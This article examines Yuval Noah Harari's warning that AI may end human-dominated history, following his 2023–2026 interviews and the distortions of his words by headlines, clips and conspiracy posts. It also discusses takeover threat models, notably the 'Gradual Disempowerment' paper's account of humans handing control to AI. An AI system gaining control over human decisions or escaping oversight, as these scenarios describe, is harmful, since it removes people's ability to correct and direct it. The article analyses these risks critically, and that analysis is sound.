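AI's ability to complete long tasks unaided doesn't show that people have given it authority. METR's researchers chose the tasks and judged the results. But long tasks make it tempting to stop checking, because closely reviewing a week's work takes time. Better evidence that authority had passed to AI would be that people had stopped reviewing important decisions or could no longer reverse them.

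### The August 2026 interview

Beddoes interviewed Harari again in August 2026, soon after a long conversation with Elon Musk. According to the summary in ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), a translation of the interview on a Russian state-owned site, humanity could lose control of AI as early as 2028. In the translated interview, Harari says AI will take over in ten years if the race continues, but that this is not inevitable and people are still in control in 2026.

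The date 2028 seems to come from a more cautious remark. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes Harari in its headline as saying that "some critical thresholds" might have been crossed by then. The summary in cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* ("We are actively handing the keys to AI") gives the same date and describes 2036 as almost certainly too late to act. Crossing a threshold could make control harder to keep without ending it, so the Russian summary overstates what he said.

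Harari had become more definite since London, where he had said that people might have five, ten or thirty years left in control. He also explained how they might give up that control, which the 2023 argument had left out. Bond markets already involve more data and mathematics than most people can follow, but AI handles both easily. People will therefore let it make more of their financial decisions, he argued, and it will create instruments too complex for any human to understand. Humans would then be like cows, whose lives depend on cheques and shares they don't understand. In a crash, a president's advisers might only be able to say that the AI recommends a certain step and that nobody knows why.

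Beddoes asked whether people would lose all trust in such a system, as many did in 2008. Harari answered that trust would move from humans to AI, and already was. He said that people who distrust journalists still get their news from algorithms, and people who distrust bankers buy cryptocurrencies. The cryptocurrency example is poor. In the Russian translation he calls cryptocurrency essentially money that AI created, but Bitcoin runs on rules that humans wrote, so by his own distinction it is closer to the coffee machine with a button. The news feed is a better example, though following a feed is very different from obeying it.

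He accepted much of what Musk had predicted. According to InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), he thought it quite likely on current trends that AI would surpass people intellectually within ten years and accordingly take control. The word "accordingly" again leaves out the premise that greater intelligence leads to control. But in the same report he also says that what matters is whether people allow greater intelligence to become political and social control. This version of his argument is better, and it explains why he objects to calling the outcome inevitable. He considers that irresponsible because it lets the people who run AI companies act as though they had no choice.

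That summer he repeated on a *Financial Times* podcast that people should not expect killer robots, as Dnevni avaz's *Umjetna inteligencija i kraj ljudske dominacije* (2026) reports. In the future he describes, people give up control mostly because AI makes better decisions than they do.

### The second conversation with Suleyman

Harari and Suleyman talked again in *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), which Microsoft published in its magazine, The Humanist Review, on 18 November. They discussed whether vastly greater intelligence would help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. Suleyman heads Microsoft's AI division, so the company has an interest in how the conversation presents both him and AI. Eight days later, in *Harari ve Suleyman’ın Yapay Zekâ Beklentisi*, Kalaycı (2026) criticized the two men from the left, calling Harari a bourgeois historian and Suleyman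 a representative of monopoly capital, and complained that they shared an ideology.

Harari and Suleyman agree on a good deal. Both oppose AI that impersonates people. Harari wants to ban legal personhood for AI, and Suleyman insists that today's models are not conscious. Their timelines are also fairly close. Suleyman expects models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest, according to *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

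They disagree mainly about whether to keep developing more powerful AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that the industry had passed a turning point on the way to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance. He is trying to build a version that stays on humanity's side, though he told Bloomberg (2025) that it was "very uncertain" how anyone would contain a system so much more powerful than people. He has said that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape human control. Harari wants voters to press politicians to slow the race now. In 2023 he welcomed Suleyman's concern about safety but said that someone outside the companies must also have a say.

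## How the quotation was reported, distorted and used

Many people know Harari's line only from headlines, short clips and social media posts. Some of these changed its meaning from the end of human dominance to human extinction or a secret plan. Meanwhile, researchers who study AI risk have developed a similar idea in more detail.

### The Fortune headline

The headline on Taylor's report of the CogX speech describes AI as "an alien threat that could wipe us out", and Taylor's opening sentence mentions human extinction. But the line quoted from the speech is about the end of "the period dominated by human beings".

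The headline also includes Harari's remark that the threat comes from California and not from outer space. In the speech, this remark followed his comparison of AI with arriving aliens, who "will take our power to control the world from us". He also warned of the moment when AI "pushes us to the back seat". Harari was talking about humans losing control, but the headline writer attached his words to extinction.

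Harari did warn of that danger, however. He told the same audience that industrial societies had needed a century or more of failed experiments, including Nazism and communism, to get things roughly right. "Maybe we don't survive it this time," he said, adding that even if we do, hundreds of millions of people might die. The headline is therefore a fair summary of that remark but a wrong paraphrase of the line about history. In the debate a day earlier, Harari had explained that by "the end of human history" he was "not talking necessarily about the destruction of humankind", according to the subtitles on VoiceTube.

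### The World Economic Forum story

The World Economic Forum (WEF) holds a yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, and conspiracy theorists often accuse it of planning to control the world. On 22 September 2023, eleven days after the London debate, a conservative blog published a post titled *WEF: AI Will ‘End Human Dominance’ in ‘Five Years’* (2023).

The post presents both speakers as agents of the World Economic Forum (WEF). It calls Harari "a senior advisor to the WEF and its founder Klaus Schwab" and Suleyman "an architect of the WEF's agenda". It describes *The Economist*, which filmed the debate, as a "Rothschild family-owned globalist outlet". The family held only a minority stake, and the label echoes an old antisemitic myth about Jewish bankers.

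The post then presents the forecast as the WEF's intention. After Harari's words about human-dominated history, it continues, "In other words, the WEF's plans for the future will ensure" that humans lose their dominance. Nobody mentions the WEF or a plan in the exchange it quotes. The post also leaves out that Harari had just said he did not know how likely Suleyman's forecast was. Suleyman had said that people could apply AI to "many, many different parts of our economy", but the post says he "gloated" that it could replace humans there.

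The post cites Harari's expression as further evidence, claiming he was "grinning from ear to ear" when Beddoes asked whether the forecast filled him with horror. She had begun the question by teasing him about how little he uses a smartphone, and he may have been smiling at that. Even a delighted smile would not show that the Forum had planned anything. The post also treats his phrase "somebody else in control" as a possible slip about the people behind the technology, although he soon explained that power was shifting "to a non-human intelligence".

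The post ends with the address of an article on Slay News, a website that calls itself alternative media. Sean Adl-Tabatabai of The People's Voice, another site, wrote a version that credits Slay News, and the Russian site NLO-MIR copied it from a third site. By then the grin had become "a massive smile", and the story claimed that AI was about to replace billions of "useless humans". In the debate, Harari had called a world without jobs unlikely in the next few decades. He worried more about a few years of very high unemployment, of the kind he said had helped Hitler to power.

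Harari's ties to the World Economic Forum are modest. He gave keynote speeches in Davos in 2018 and 2020 and returned in January 2026, when the Forum's session page listed him as a research fellow at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Forum has also published one of his Davos speeches and chosen one of his books for its book club. Its profile of him lists his professorship at the Hebrew University and no position at the Forum. A Forum spokesman said that Harari was neither an adviser nor an employee (Summers, 2023, *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words*), and the Forum's head of media also denied any affiliation (Kirmani, 2023, *Social media posts falsely label Yuval Noah Harari a WEF official*).

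Both corrections appeared before the London debate and responded to earlier distortions. Kirmani was checking a July article in The People's Voice, whose headline claimed that Harari wanted "dangerous conspiracy theorists" eliminated. Summers was checking a June story in Slay News, which reported that the Forum wanted AI to rewrite the Bible. Harari had told an interviewer in Lisbon that AI could write a new Bible and that there might soon be "religions that are actually correct". PolitiFact quotes the whole passage, which shows he meant that religions have always claimed a superhuman author for their holy books, and that with AI the claim could come true. Snopes wrongly wrote that Harari never spoke the words "actually correct", because it had looked for them in the Montreux talk instead of the Lisbon interview. The September blog post repeated the Bible story anyway.

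### Clips and summaries

Harari's April talk lasts 41 minutes and had about 2.3 million plays by 21 November 2024. The full London debate lasts 46 minutes and had 857,229 views by 4 May 2024. Much shorter clips also circulated. According to the title of one 57-second clip, Harari "believes AI is the end of human-dominated history". The title keeps the qualifier "human-dominated" but drops "potentially", which turns a possibility into a firm belief. The official description of the April video instead phrases the idea as a question.

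Other retellings kept "potentially" but left out Harari's qualification that he meant only the end of the human-dominated part of history. The climate programme Radio Ecoshock introduced clips of the talk with the words "What we are potentially talking about is the end of human history". Someone who reads only that sentence could easily think it means that everyone dies. The presenter, Alex Smith, did add that people might find themselves in a culture that AI designs and runs, which is close to what Harari meant.

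Harari did not say "potentially" in the London line, so a short clip can repeat him exactly and still mislead by leaving out his "I don't know" and the forecast by Suleyman to which he was responding.

Under the April video, a viewer posted a GPT-4 summary that said AI could bring "not just the end of history, but the end of the human-dominated part". Harari had said that it was not the end of history, "just" the end of that part. He had used "just" to limit his claim, and the summary moved the word in a way that broadened it.

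In August 2023 an X account called Wall Street Silver shared a clip from the Montreux talk in which Harari says that "we don't need to implant chips in people's brains" to control them. The caption introduced him as Schwab's adviser, so "we" seemed to mean people who wanted to control others. Kulkarni (2023), in *Yuval Noah Harari’s video on AI falsely linked to a conspiracy theory*, compared the post with the talk. Harari was contradicting conspiracy theorists who believe in such chips and warning that AI could manipulate people through language alone.

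### Existential risk and the extinction statement

Harari had connected AI with human survival months before the Fortune report. On 24 May 2023 he spoke by video with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at C2 Montreal, a business conference. Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, quotes Harari as calling AI "an existential risk for humanity". Researchers use this term for anything that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, so it covers disempowerment as well as extinction.

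Harari said that AI "can take power away from us". He also said of another failed experiment like Nazism or Soviet communism that "we won't survive it", which was firmer than the "maybe" he used in September. In both cities, however, he feared that societies would make terrible mistakes while learning to live with AI, and he told the Montreal audience that the problem was ultimately "us, not AI". Bengio was more concerned that future systems could get out of control. He thought machines as intelligent as humans might be a few years or a few decades away, and that this uncertainty was a reason to prepare for the worst.

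Harari and Bengio went on working together. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", an October 2023 paper they co-wrote with others, warned of the marginalisation or even the extinction of humanity. LawZero, an AI safety organisation that Bengio founded, now lists Harari on its website.

Six days after the Montreal conversation, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and technology leaders signed the statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

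The statement and Harari's line are easy to confuse, and Radio Ecoshock presented them in the same programme, but someone could accept either and reject the other. An engineer might fear that AI will help terrorists make a deadly virus but doubt that it will ever run a government. A historian might expect machines to write laws without expecting humanity to die out. The statement also gives no mechanism for extinction, whereas Harari described how he thought humans might lose their dominance.

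### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more complete account of that loss. It does not cite Harari's talks or books, but it describes much the same outcome. It sets out a six-step mechanism in which no AI has to seize power or even want it.

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because these systems need human work and thought.
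3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. Trouble spreads between systems. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that let it replace more.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and they may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

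Taxation is an example of how the second and third steps work. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to be educated, productive and willing to pay. If most of its money comes from AI companies, it needs its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can listen less to their people. Soldiers and police officers also limit what rulers can do because they can refuse an order, which automated forces might not do.

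This account explains why people would give up authority, which Harari's 2023 argument about decisions did not. Firms that insist on checking everything an AI does will be slower than rivals that don't, and countries face the same pressure. People can end up handing over control even if no one thinks it is wise, because those who refuse keep losing to those who agree.

The paper also adds to his argument from language. Until now every idea has needed human minds to spread it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can keep an ideology going by themselves, that limit weakens.

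Human culture might nevertheless flourish. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in. They call a similar future for humanity relative disempowerment, which is very close to what Harari meant by the end of human-dominated history. Under absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford or obtain what they need to live. This could end in extinction, but Harari's claim could be true without it.

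Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can do harm as easily as it can provide restraint. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry used its money to shape both laws and attitudes. A remedy may also move the problem from one system to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend less on the market but more on the state. And since companies, governments and individuals all gain by using more AI, the pressure to use it comes from all of them at once.

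The reply shows only that checks and balances can fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance and conflict that would probably follow. This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes and protest, and think people can still change course. But they expect countries that hold back to fall behind, so they and Jedlička mainly disagree about how strong the resistance would be.

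Jedlička also argues that what people believe about AI may cause upheaval before the technology does. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. If he is right, it matters which version of Harari's line people hear. Someone who believes the Forum is plotting to replace humanity will fight the Forum and give less attention to the companies that build AI.

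### "Fascism is still human"

On 5 October 2026 Harari spoke in London with the journalists Maria Ressa and Carole Cadwalladr. The Nerve published an extract, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), under a headline that quotes him: "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human."

The remark suggests that he fears the end of human rule more than even the worst human government. It does not show whether he fears extinction more than disempowerment, since on this view both would be worse than fascism. But elsewhere in the conversation he described the danger as a loss of control, with the world "in the hands of something else".

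Kulveit and colleagues' point about ideologies offers one reason for his ranking. Fascist regimes needed people to work and fight for them, and people could defeat them. A system that didn't need people might last much longer. But a government isn't better just because humans run it. Someone living under a murderous dictator might reasonably prefer a machine that kept its subjects safe and fed, even if they could never vote it out. Harari's ranking is most convincing if the machine would treat people badly, or if nobody could stop it once it started to.

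### Common versions of the line

| Version | Where it appeared | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may end the human-dominated part of history | The April 2023 talk | Accurate | Keeps both the "potentially" and the limit |
| History will go on, but perhaps as the story of AI agents | Harris and Raskin | Accurate | Different words, same claim |
| AI is the end of human-dominated history | Title of a 57-second clip | Shortened | Drops "potentially" |
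| We are potentially talking about the end of human history | Radio Ecoshock | Shortened | Omits that history would continue |
| AI could wipe us out | Headline on Taylor's report | False as a version of this line | Harari raised extinction in a separate remark |
| Not just the end of history, but the end of the human-dominated part | GPT-4's summary of the April talk | False | Turns the limit into an escalation |
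| The World Economic Forum plans to end human dominance | Slay News and its copies | False | Harari gave a warning and does not work for the Forum |
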